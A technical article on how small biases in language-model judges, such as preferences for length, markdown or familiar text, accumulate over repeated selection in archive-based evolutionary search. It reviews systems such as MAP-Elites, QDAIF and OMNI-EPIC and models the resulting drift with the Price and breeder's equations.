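# How small biases in a language-model judge add up over repeated selection in open-ended archives

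## Archive-based search and where a language model makes the choices

Evolutionary search methods look for good designs by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. A program starts with a few candidates, such as robot bodies, pieces of code or short stories. It makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, and uses the better ones as parents for the next round, or *generation*. A candidate's score is called its *fitness*, a change to one parent is a *mutation*, and a mixture of two parents is a *crossover*.

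Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models for parts of this cycle. A model can write the altered copies, and it can also act as a *judge*, deciding which copies survive. Judges have known biases. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a preference for longer outputs and a sensitivity to the order in which items appear. A slight bias does little harm in a single comparison, but in an evolutionary search the winners of one comparison supply the material for the next, so the same bias acts repeatedly on its own results, perhaps thousands of times. How much it adds up depends partly on which steps the model performs, and systems with similar descriptions differ a good deal on this.

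Many evolutionary methods look for a single best solution. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes how such searches tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions and then stop making progress, especially when the best design can only be reached through bad ones. One remedy is an *archive*, a stored collection of items that differ from each other. The program draws parents from the whole collection, so a mediocre item that is kept because it is the best of its kind may turn out to be a stepping stone to a better one.

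*Loreley* (2026) describes a system that evolves whole software repositories. In six of seven runs, the winning program could be traced back to at least one program that scored below the best found so far when it entered the archive. A rule that keeps only the current leader would have dropped that program. In four of the six runs, it was a direct ancestor of the winner. In the other two, the link is weaker because it runs through programs that the system showed to the model as inspiration, which the model may not have used.

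### MAP-Elites, step by step

MAP-Elites is the best-known archive algorithm, and several of the systems below are variations on it. The user chooses a performance measure *f*(*x*), which scores each candidate *x*, and a short list of features *b*(*x*) on which the archived candidates should differ. In Mouret and Clune's running example, the candidates are robot designs, *f* is speed, and the features are height, weight and energy use per meter. The program divides each feature's range into intervals, which together form a grid of *cells*. The candidate currently in a cell is that cell's *elite*. The algorithm then runs as follows.

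1. Generate some random candidates, measure their performance and features, and put each in the cell where it belongs. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy by mutation, crossover or both. The result is the offspring *x*′.
4. Measure *f*(*x*′) and *b*(*x*′).
5. Go to the cell that *b*(*x*′) points to. If it is empty, *x*′ moves in. If *x* already lives there, *x*′ replaces it when *f*(*x*′) > *f*(*x*). Otherwise *x*′ goes in the bin.
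6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 picks parents without regard to fitness, so a high score doesn't give an elite extra offspring. All selection happens in step 5, where a newcomer competes only with the current occupant of its own cell. A tall, heavy robot never has to outrun a short, light one. Offspring can also land in a different cell from their parent. If the offspring of a 20-kilogram robot weighs 30 kilograms, it competes with the 30-kilogram elite, or takes the cell unopposed if it is empty. Mouret and Clune count this movement between cells among the reasons the method works, because a good design for one cell often begins as a design for another.

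The six steps don't specify where *f* and *b* come from. A program can obtain them by running the candidate and recording what happens, which gives *measured* fitness, or by showing the candidate to a language model and using its reply, which gives *judged* fitness. A model's preferences can affect which candidates are proposed in both cases, but they affect which candidates survive only when fitness is judged.

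### Measured fitness: ELM and Promptbreeder

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called ELM, which uses a language model for step 3 of MAP-Elites and leaves the other steps unchanged. Each candidate is a Python program that outputs the design of a two-dimensional robot made of masses and springs. The robot then has to walk in a simulated world called Sodarace. The *variation operator*, which makes new items from existing ones, is a "diff model" with 300 million parameters, trained on edits that programmers made to files on GitHub and the messages describing those edits. ELM gives the model a program and one of three stock messages, such as a request for a small change, and the model writes the edit.

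The simulator measures each robot's fitness as the distance its center of mass travels along the ground in a fixed time. The robot's height, width and mass determine which of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells it belongs to. Each run used 1,024,000 evaluations.

The model strongly influences the proposals. In a side test, Lehman and colleagues planted five bugs in a short program and asked for a repair in a single step. The diff model could make the repair, but conventional random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials. However, fitness in step 5 does not depend on how natural a program looks to the model, so a tidy program whose robot stands still scores zero.

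Selection can affect later proposals through further training. Lehman and colleagues also trained the diff model on edits that the archive had accepted, and the search improved greatly. The edits the model tends to propose then depend on past selection, though ELM still selected by distance walked.

*Language Model Crossover* (2023) replaced the specially trained diff model with an ordinary prompt. The program pastes several existing items into the prompt, and the model continues the series with a new one. With the largest model tested, about 30% of the offspring on the Sodarace task were valid robots. One of the judged systems described below uses the same operator.

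*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, describes a system that evolves prompts, the instructions placed before a question to get better answers from a model. The system keeps a fixed population of 50 units rather than a growing archive. Each unit typically holds two task-prompts and a "mutation-prompt", an instruction for rewriting them. The program draws two units and compares their fitness, measured by their success on a random batch of 100 training questions. It then copies the winner, has the model mutate the copy, and overwrites the loser with it. A run lasts 20 to 30 generations. The model writes every variant using one of nine operators, some of which also rewrite the mutation-prompts, so the system also evolves how it makes changes.

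When prompts were selected by measured accuracy, the winners could be short or long. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the best prompt used without worked examples was little more than the word "SOLUTION". It scored 83.9%, against 80.2% for a full sentence of encouragement found by a rival method. On a hate-speech classification task, the winner was a pair of fairly long prompts that scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line instruction written by hand. A judge asked to read the candidates and pick the better instruction seems very unlikely to choose "SOLUTION".

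Measured fitness also has errors. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a prompt's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the worse of two similar prompts will often score higher. But these errors favor short prompts as often as long ones. Any steady push toward a particular style in ELM or Promptbreeder therefore has to come from the model that writes the variants, which can shift text toward common forms, or from a real link between style and results.

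### Judged fitness: OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and QDAIF

In training, an artificial agent that can practice any task may spend forever on trivial variations, such as laying out the silverware in slightly new ways. Attempts to define "interesting" by formula had tended to reward behavior that satisfied the formula but wasn't interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed asking a language model instead, on the theory that a system trained on so much human writing has absorbed what people find interesting.

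The version of OMNI for a fixed list of tasks first gives each task a sampling weight based on learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. A model (GPT-3 in one environment, GPT-4 in another) then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring, given what the agent already does well, but writes no new ones. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. The main test environment held 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were far too hard. If the 105 feasible tasks all showed equal learning progress, boring tasks would take up 86% of the practice on feasible tasks without the judge, and about 0.6% with a judge that sorted every task correctly. Labeling a task boring therefore almost stops the agent from practicing it, but the label can be reversed because the task stays on the list.

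*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this to an open-ended loop in which the models also write the tasks. The archive starts with three task descriptions for a simulated robot. The program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task, then writes the code for the simulated world and its rewards. If the code still fails to run after five repair attempts, the program drops the task.

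Next comes the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It receives the new task along with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and answers yes or no to the question of whether the new one is interesting. A "no" ends the matter, and the task is gone. After a "yes" the robot trains on the task. If it fails, the program revises the task and tries again, up to a limit. The task then enters the archive whether or not the robot learned it, with a label recording the outcome. So robot performance, the one thing in the loop that resembles measured fitness, decides how the archive files a task and has no say in whether the task stays. (Even that label rests on a success test that a model wrote as code. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with its results 72.7% of the time.)

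The judge's instructions are broad. A task needs only to be novel, surprising, fun to watch, useful, or not too easy for the robot at its present level. The last criterion also mentions progress toward more complex challenges, so the designers partly intended the tasks in an OMNI-EPIC archive to grow more elaborate. That growth is not evidence of judge bias without a comparison between tasks that are equally good on the stated criteria.

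It is also unclear how much the judge affects which tasks enter the archive. In one run with full training, Faldor and colleagues report that 16 tasks were learned, 6 failed and 1 was rejected as uninteresting. A judge that rejects one task in 23 can have little influence on selection, whatever its biases. They found that removing the "interestingness" component made the archive less diverse, but this removed both the judge and the request for interesting tasks in the writer's prompt, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

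*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF, 2023) gives a model the most control of all these systems. It applies MAP-Elites to creative writing: opinions about eating vegetables, stories about a spy and a politician, and poems. The variation operator is the few-shot prompt from *Language Model Crossover*, with archived texts as the examples. A separate model, fine-tuned to give feedback, supplies both quantities that MAP-Elites needs.

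To measure quality, the program asks that model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story on the requested topic. The quality score *f* compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no". For the features, the program asks a similar question, such as whether an opinion is positive or negative, and converts the probabilities into a position on the grid. Equal steps in these numbers did not match equal steps in meaning, so the designers made the cells narrower toward the ends of the scale.

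So the judge in QDAIF decides which cell a text goes to, and therefore which text it competes with, and then decides which of the two is better. The quality score is continuous and step 5 requires no minimum margin. If a careful reader would call two stories equally good, but a flourish in one slightly raises the probability of "yes", that story takes the cell and becomes a parent. Human raters in the same study agreed reasonably well with the model's evaluations, but that level of agreement easily allows for differences this small.

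### Judges in the archives of 2025 and 2026

Judged archives are still in use. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026), in *QD-Rec*, build one without a grid for business and reading decisions. Each item pairs an existing thing, such as a company to acquire, with a written reason for choosing it. A judge compares each new item with its three nearest neighbors in the archive and admits it if it is novel. If it is not, the judge must choose between the new item and its nearest neighbor. It sees the two in random order, without scores and without knowing which is new. The rejected item is removed from the archive or, if it is the new one, not admitted.

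The random order addresses position bias, and the anonymity addresses any preference for newcomers. Ishida and colleagues also chose a judge from a different model family than the writer, to keep it from favoring its own kind of prose. These measures don't address a general preference, such as one for longer reasons. Because the rules forbid ties, the judge must pick a winner even when two reasons are equally good, and any slight bias it has will then decide the result. Children's books, one of the four test domains, avoid this problem at the replacement step because a real reader's rating is used there instead of the judge.

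Ishida and colleagues credit the admission scheme to two systems from 2025: Automated Capability Discovery, which collects tasks that reveal what a model can do, and a version of MAP-Elites by Dharna and colleagues that works without hand-picked feature dimensions. *Evolution without an Oracle* goes further by using a judge as its only fitness function. The judge's written criticism also guides the next round of edits. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a search could produce solutions that merely suit the judge's biases. Their own runs, with four candidates and three rounds, are probably too short to show biases accumulating slowly, and they keep no archive.

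Other recent archive-based systems still use measured fitness. *DEI* (2026) takes fitness from a simulator and gets its variety by using several model families as writers. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems for discovering algorithms, rely on scores that a program can compute. The table compares the main loops.

| System | Who writes the variants | Who judges | What the verdict does | What the system keeps |
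|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | A model trained on code edits | A physics simulator, by distance traveled | Fills an empty cell or replaces a slower occupant | The best robot program in each cell |
| Promptbreeder | A language model, by nine operators | Success on 100 training questions | Overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner | A population of 50 units |
| OMNI (fixed task list) | No one; the list is given | A language model, alongside measured learning progress | Cuts a boring task's sampling weight to a thousandth | Every task |
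| OMNI-EPIC | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o, against the ten most similar tasks | Admits the task to training or discards it | Every task that passes, learned or failed |
| QDAIF | A language model shown archived texts | A second language model, for both quality and features | Assigns the cell and replaces a lower-scoring occupant | The highest-scoring text in each cell |
| QD-Rec | A Claude model shown three archived reasons | A GPT model (in one domain, a reader's ratings settle replacement) | Admits novel items; otherwise settles a duel with the nearest neighbor | Novel items and the winners of duels |

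## What counts as a judge's bias, and how large it is in one judgment

The judges in QDAIF and QD-Rec often have to choose between two items that a careful reader would call equally good. A *judge bias* is a systematic preference for a trait among items that are equal in the quality the judge should assess. A trait is any measurable property other than that quality, such as length, elaborateness or closeness to common themes. An unbiased judge would pick the longer of two equally good items about half the time.

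*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias formally. It treats the verdict as a function of each answer's task-related quality *Q*, its task-irrelevant attributes *Z*, and the context *C* in which the judge sees it. An ideal verdict depends only on *Q*. The judge is biased if changes in *Z* or *C* systematically change the verdict while *Q* stays fixed. This definition excludes plain mistakes, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, where the judge has misjudged *Q* but hasn't shown a preference for any trait.

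Random error isn't bias, because it has no direction. A judge may choose one story today and the other tomorrow, but over many pairs of equally good stories, its random errors favor the longer story as often as the shorter one. A preference for whichever item comes first in the prompt is a bias under Zhou and colleagues' definition. But position is a property of the prompt, not the item, so shuffling the order turns this preference into extra noise in the choice between long and short stories.

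A preference for length can also be legitimate. If the longer of two proofs covers a case that the shorter one leaves out, the judge should prefer it. Preferring the longer proof is a bias when both are complete.

Disagreement among people is harder to deal with, because the definition assumes that quality can be held equal. Suppose half of all readers prefer a spare story and half prefer an ornate one. A judge can side with either half on a single pair without being wrong. But if it picks the ornate story in 90% of such pairs, the archive will contain far more ornate stories than those readers would have chosen. If the judge stands in for a population of readers, the sensible baseline is the share of readers who prefer the trait, which need not be 50%.

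### A story that is longer and also richer

A judge might compare a 300-word version of QDAIF's story about a spy and a politician with a 450-word version that adds a subplot about the politician's debts. If it picks the longer version, we can't tell from that choice alone whether the judge is biased.

Two more versions would help: the short story padded to 450 words, and the story with the subplot told in 300 words. If the judge prefers the 300-word story with the subplot to the original short one, it rewards richness at a fixed length, which is legitimate if richness is part of what makes a story good. If it prefers the padded story to the original, it rewards length itself.

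Suppose two stories are otherwise equal, but one is longer because it has a subplot. The subplot is worth 0.3 points on the judge's scale, and the judge's bias toward length adds another 0.2. The longer story deserves to win, so the bias doesn't change the result. But if the subplot were worth −0.1, the longer story would still win by 0.1 points, even though it is worse. So a biased judge can choose correctly in most comparisons and make mistakes mainly in the close ones.

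*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides an answer's win rate into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which does depend on length. In the paper's experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. That makes some of the preference for long answers easier to defend, but only where the user wants more information.

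*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) treats informativeness as a possible bias in judges that evaluate answers about images. When the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When that share rose to half, they did only slightly better than guessing. Whether informativeness counts as quality or only as a trait of the answer can therefore depend on the judge's instructions.

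### Ways of measuring it

The most direct test of bias uses matched pairs of answers that differ in one trait. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length to check whether the judges could tell when the extra length was useful.

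Rewriting an answer can easily change several things at once. To test for vagueness, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses one instruction to turn an answer into a broad overview and another to make it cover a single aspect in more depth at roughly the same length, so that length can't explain the judge's choice. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses existing pairs of answers instead of rewriting them. It subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better.

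Experimenters usually show each pair in both orders, which also helps to tell random error from position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often the two orders should give different winners in each case. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, independently of the order, the winners differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%. If the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, they differ with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below 50%. In the paper's data, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for judges from Google's Gemma family. Judges that ignored the content would produce the Gemma figure if they picked the first answer about 88% of the time.

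Awuni and colleagues score a reversed pair as half a win for each side. This cancels the position bias, but it also discards any real preference on that pair, so biases measured this way may come out too small.

When pairs differ in many ways, a regression can estimate the effect of one trait with the others held fixed. The outcome is usually the log-odds of winning, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the coefficient is the change in log-odds when the trait rises by one unit. The weak point is the measure of quality. If it misses something that makes longer answers better, the estimate of length bias will include that effect. Awuni and colleagues checked their quality measure against blind human ratings, but their two annotators agreed with each other on only 66.5% of the items.

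### Length and elaborateness

By 2024 researchers had reported most of the biases discussed here. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes findings from 2023 on verbosity, position and self-preference, and one from 2024 that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. More recent studies show that the size of these biases, and sometimes their direction, varies a lot between judges.

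Soumik tested five judges for length bias and formatting bias. In the formatting test, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer or the formatted answer.

| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
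| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

All five judges picked the complete answer over the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases, so Llama and the two Gemini models reward both completeness and padding. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as high as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no length bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which could have made the two Gemini judges favor it, but Llama had the highest score and is not a Gemini model.

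The markdown scores are larger, and a human comparison suggests they reflect more than better readability. On 30 of the pairs, two annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. Two people and 30 pairs are a rough baseline, but the gap for those four judges is wide. Claude's scores also show that a judge can be strict about padding and still favor markdown.

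Zhou and colleagues started from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They had a model remove a trait from the better answer and add it to the worse one, then counted how often a judge's correct verdict became wrong. These are the percentages for four of their 18 judges, where "authority" means citations and references to experts.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
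| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 |

The items in these pairs are not equally good, so the numbers measure how often a trait outweighs a difference in quality. They also include ordinary inconsistency. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong after the rewriting and 291 went from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, or about 2%. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts are 1,087 and 118, a net loss of about 22%. So GPT-3.5 Turbo has a strong directional bias, while much of Claude's flipping looks like noise.

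*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for traits that bias seven small open models when they act as judges. Adding these traits to wrong answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. That average is probably too high, because the program kept only traits that had raised errors on the same test set.

In some cases, length hardly matters. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and judge score was at most 0.15, and GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of specially trained models but didn't score higher. These comparisons didn't hold quality fixed, though, so weaker content in the longer answers could have offset a bonus for length.

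The evidence on ornate style in fiction is less direct, because it comes from models choosing elements for a story rather than comparing two finished stories. *Style over Story* (2025) had models select among narrative elements, and they favored style over events and characters. Within style, they preferred general tone and mood to the manner of particular authors. A judge with these preferences would reward atmosphere at the expense of plot.

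### Familiarity

A judge may also favor text that resembles its own. Raw win rates are a poor measure of this bias, since a judge that often picks its own family's answers may do so because they are better. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, in 9,312 judgments over 194 prompts. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge rated its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 percentage points more support than it gave other answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no difference for Yi. But every other judge also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more support from their own judge than from the others. The average over the four families was 6.7 points.

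Studies conflict on full self-preference, where a model favors its own answers when judging them. A judge that finds a question hard may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts only the judge's extra support for its own wrong answer over a similarly wrong one from a comparable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten recent judges. The raw gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and for other models' answers ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for confounds. In a medical test, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked that same answer. Hiding which model wrote the answer barely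 reduced this preference, which suggests that judges are responding to the text rather than the model's name.

These comparisons between families matter less for an archive. If one model writes every item, any bonus for that model's prose goes to all candidates equally and can't affect which one wins. But the items can still differ in how predictable they are to the judge, and this can affect the result. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability by the average log-probability that the judge assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the first 400 characters. With quality, length, style and family held fixed, an advantage of one standard deviation in predictability added 0.144 to the log-odds of winning, so an answer with that advantage would beat an otherwise equal one about 53.6% of the time.

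Awuni and colleagues do not call this effect causal, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and better liked. Their pairs also came from different model families, and the effect may differ among texts by a single writer. Not every judge favors the familiar. Lai and colleagues found, among other biases, a "novelty bias", the tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

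### Interestingness

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a judge to assess what is interesting. These assessments need separate treatment because there is no correct answer to check them against, only the opinions of people, who often disagree.

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rate mathematics problems. Each of 63 people recruited online rated the interestingness and difficulty of ten problems on a scale from 0 to 100, drawn from a set of 18 that were mostly contest problems and handwritten variants of them. Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each. The squared correlation (*R*²) between a model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Between two halves of the human raters, *R*² was 0.72, so the best models predicted the average opinion about as well as another group of people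 would.

The models were less good at reflecting the spread of opinion, and most gave ratings distributed quite differently from the human ones. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various reasons were for finding a problem interesting. The contestants' answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", whereas most models, asked 50 times, used only one or two levels for each reason.

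The reasoning models probably also have a trait bias. The *R*² between interestingness and difficulty averaged 0.47 for an individual person but was 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A judge like this may treat "hard" as nearly the same as "interesting", and so prefer the harder of two problems that people would find equally interesting.

All of these ratings were for problems written by people, while an archive consists mostly of items written by models. Mishra and colleagues therefore had three models write 90 competition problems, threw out the invalid ones, and collected 360 ratings from 30 new participants. The models that agreed best with people on the human-written problems were not reliably the best on the model-written ones. Across models, the correlation between agreement on the two sets was −0.45, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.165). The best judge of the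 model-written problems correlated at only 0.336 with the human ratings, an *R*² of about 0.11.

This experiment removes the usual reason for trusting an archive's judge, which is that it did well on a test made of human-written examples. But the experiment is small, and it doesn't show that good judges of human work are bad judges of model work. The lower agreement may come partly from having fewer ratings. Another possible reason is that the two kinds of problem differ systematically. When Mishra and colleagues mapped the problems by similarity of meaning, the human-written and model-written ones formed separate clusters.

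Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, ran a comparable study with 1,000 photographs from Flickr. They first asked people and GPT-4o whether each photograph was interesting, yes or no. Both said yes to almost every photograph, which may help explain why OMNI-EPIC's GPT-4o judge rejected so few tasks.

They then paired the images and asked which of the two was more interesting. The 553 paid workers gave five answers for each of 2,500 pairs. GPT-4o saw every pair in both orders, and in 36% of them it chose whichever image came second both times. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the human majority 66.2% of the time. Agreement was 73.8% where at least four of the five workers had made the same choice, and 56.5% where they were more divided. GPT-4o gave consistent answers on 95.5% of the pairs.

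A judge this consistent on questions that divide people will push selection in some direction whenever its choices follow a trait. Abdullahu and Grabner found some possible traits by grouping GPT-4o's explanations. GPT-4o praised the vivid color or action in certain images that the workers had never preferred in any comparison. The workers' choices are a noisy standard too, since they earned one cent per answer and often gave only a word like "nice" as their reason.

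### A scoring model

To follow a bias over many selections, it helps to write the judge's score for an item as a sum:

score = quality + *b* × trait + noise

The trait is measured in standard deviations from the archive's average, and the bias, *b*, is the number of points the judge adds for each standard deviation of the trait. The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and is independent for each item. It covers everything else that moves the score, including quirks in how the judge reads a particular text, so making the judge's answers repeatable doesn't remove it.

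The item with the higher score wins. If two items have equal quality and one is a standard deviation higher in the trait, the expected gap between their scores is *b*. The noise in that gap comes from both items, so its standard deviation is √2, and the item with more of the trait wins with probability Φ(*b*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is about 53% for *b* = 0.1 and 64% for *b* = 0.5. It depends on the ratio of bias to noise, so a more consistent judge with the same bias favors the trait more often. Halving the noise while *b* stays at 0.1 raises the win rate to about 56%.

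A *b* of 0.1 is realistic for familiarity. The 53.6% from Awuni and colleagues' regression corresponds to a *b* of about 0.13, or about 0.09 after converting from differences between answers to single answers, assuming the predictability of the two answers is independent. For length, *b* depends on how much the items in the archive vary in length. Llama's score of +0.44 means that text 2.8 times as long wins 72% of pairs, counting ties as half, which requires a gap of 0.82 points. If the bonus grows with the logarithm of length, *b* would be about 0.11 in an archive where one standard deviation means 15% more words, and about 0.32 where it means 50% more. Markdown gets a larger bonus from Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 1.7 points by the same calculation.

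In the model, each additional unit of the trait earns the same bonus, but that can't stay true as the trait increases without limit. In the polymer study, for example, answers with the top score were shorter on average than those scored one point lower.

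## How a small preference grows over generations

With a bias of *b* = 0.1, the judge in the scoring model favors the trait only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The argument that such a judge can still cause a large change over many generations has five premises:

1. At equal quality, the judge favors the trait.
2. The judge's verdict decides which items reproduce.
3. Offspring inherit at least part of their parents' trait.
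4. Fresh variation in the trait keeps appearing.
5. Nothing pushes the trait back.

If all five are true, the parents in each generation have slightly more of the trait than the candidates they were chosen from. Their offspring keep part of that increase, so the next selection starts from a higher average. The result is *drift*, a sustained movement of the average in one direction.

The argument fails if any premise is false. It doesn't apply to ELM, which has no judge, or to OMNI's fixed task list, which has no offspring. Without fresh variation, selection could spread the longest stories already in an archive but never produce a longer one. A word limit could also counter the growth in length, as could a writing model that keeps returning stories to its usual length.

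### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into a part caused by selection and a part caused by everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a short derivation. Let item *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of one generation, and let *q*ᵢ′ be the share of the next generation that descends from it. The item's trait value is *z*ᵢ, and its offspring have an average trait value of *z*ᵢ′. The average trait is then Σ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ before and Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ after. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ, gives

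Δz̄ = Σ(*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*q*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the change that occurs because some items leave more offspring than others. The right-hand sum is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents. The equation usually appears in statistical notation:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *w* is an item's fitness, here the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*.
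- *z* is an item's trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when items with more of the trait leave more offspring.
- Δ*z* is the average trait of an item's offspring minus the item's own trait.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of *w* × Δ*z* over all items. Items without offspring add nothing to it.

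Suppose an archive holds four stories of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, with an average of 350. The judge picks the 300-word and 500-word stories, and each gets two offspring, so the values of *w* are 0, 2, 0 and 2, with an average of 1. The covariance is (2 × 300 + 2 × 500)/4 − 350 = 50 words. If the 300-word story's offspring average 310 words and the 500-word story's average 470, Δ*z* is +10 for the first parent and −30 for the second, and E(*w*Δ*z*) is (2 × 10 − 2 × 30)/4 = −10 words. The average therefore rises by 50 − 10 = 40 words, to 390.

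The equation is not limited to biology. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs, with the unpredictability of the notes as the trait. It requires only two generations, a measurable trait and a record of which items influenced which. An archive program that logs the parents of every new item already keeps that record.

Critics have called the equation a tautology, since it is true of any two linked populations whatever happened between them. Frank also calls it a tautology but doesn't regard that as an objection. He values the equation for separating selection from other causes. He also points out that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. That requires assumptions about how selection and inheritance work in later generations.

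### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler equation that includes an assumption about inheritance:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is the *selection differential*, the average trait of the chosen parents minus the average of all candidates. In the story example, it is 400 − 350 = 50 words, the same as the covariance. *R* is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next, which was 40 words. *h*² is the *heritability*, the share of the parents' advantage that passes to their offspring, here 40/50 = 0.8. (The square is a historical notation, and there is nothing to square.)

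In biology, heritability is below 1 because part of what makes a parent unusual comes from its surroundings and doesn't pass to its offspring. A writing model could also bring heritability below 1 in an archive by shortening long stories a little and lengthening short ones.

The breeder's equation assumes that the writer has no general tendency to lengthen or shorten. Frank gives another version of the Price equation that allows for one. When average fitness is 1, it becomes

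Δz̄ = *h*²*S* + E(Δ*z*)

E(Δ*z*) is the average change from parent to offspring over all items, whether or not the judge picked them. If offspring of the two rejected stories would have averaged 230 and 390 words, the four changes are +30, +10, −10 and −30. These average zero, so the writer doesn't change length on average, and the judge accounts for the whole 40-word rise. If the writer also added 15 words to every offspring, the average would rise by 55 words with the same judge.

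This version is convenient for separating the judge's effect from the writer's, but it needs data that an ordinary run doesn't produce, because the model must also rewrite the rejected items. Frank also notes that it can mislead. If the writer distorts only items that never reproduce, E(Δ*z*) will include a change that has no effect on the population.

### Fifty generations with a bias of 0.1

Suppose each generation has 100 candidates, the judge scores them all, and the top 20 become parents of the next 100. Quality, trait and noise are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's bias *b* is 0.1 and heritability is 0.8. The variances of the score's three parts add, so its standard deviation is √(1 + 0.1² + 1) ≈ 1.42.

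On a normal distribution, the top 20% score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Breeders call this number the *selection intensity*, *i*. The judge selects on the total score, and the trait's correlation with that score is only 0.1/1.42 ≈ 0.07, so the trait's selection differential is 1.40 × 0.07 ≈ 0.099 standard deviations. Multiplying by the heritability, *h*² = 0.8, gives a response of about 0.079 standard deviations per generation. Selecting directly on a trait with standard deviation σ gives a response of *ih*²σ, as Iowa State University's *Selection Response* shows, which here would be 1.40 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.12 standard deviations per generation.

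After 50 generations, the average has moved about 4 standard deviations. Only about one item in 25,000 in the first generation would have had that much of the trait.

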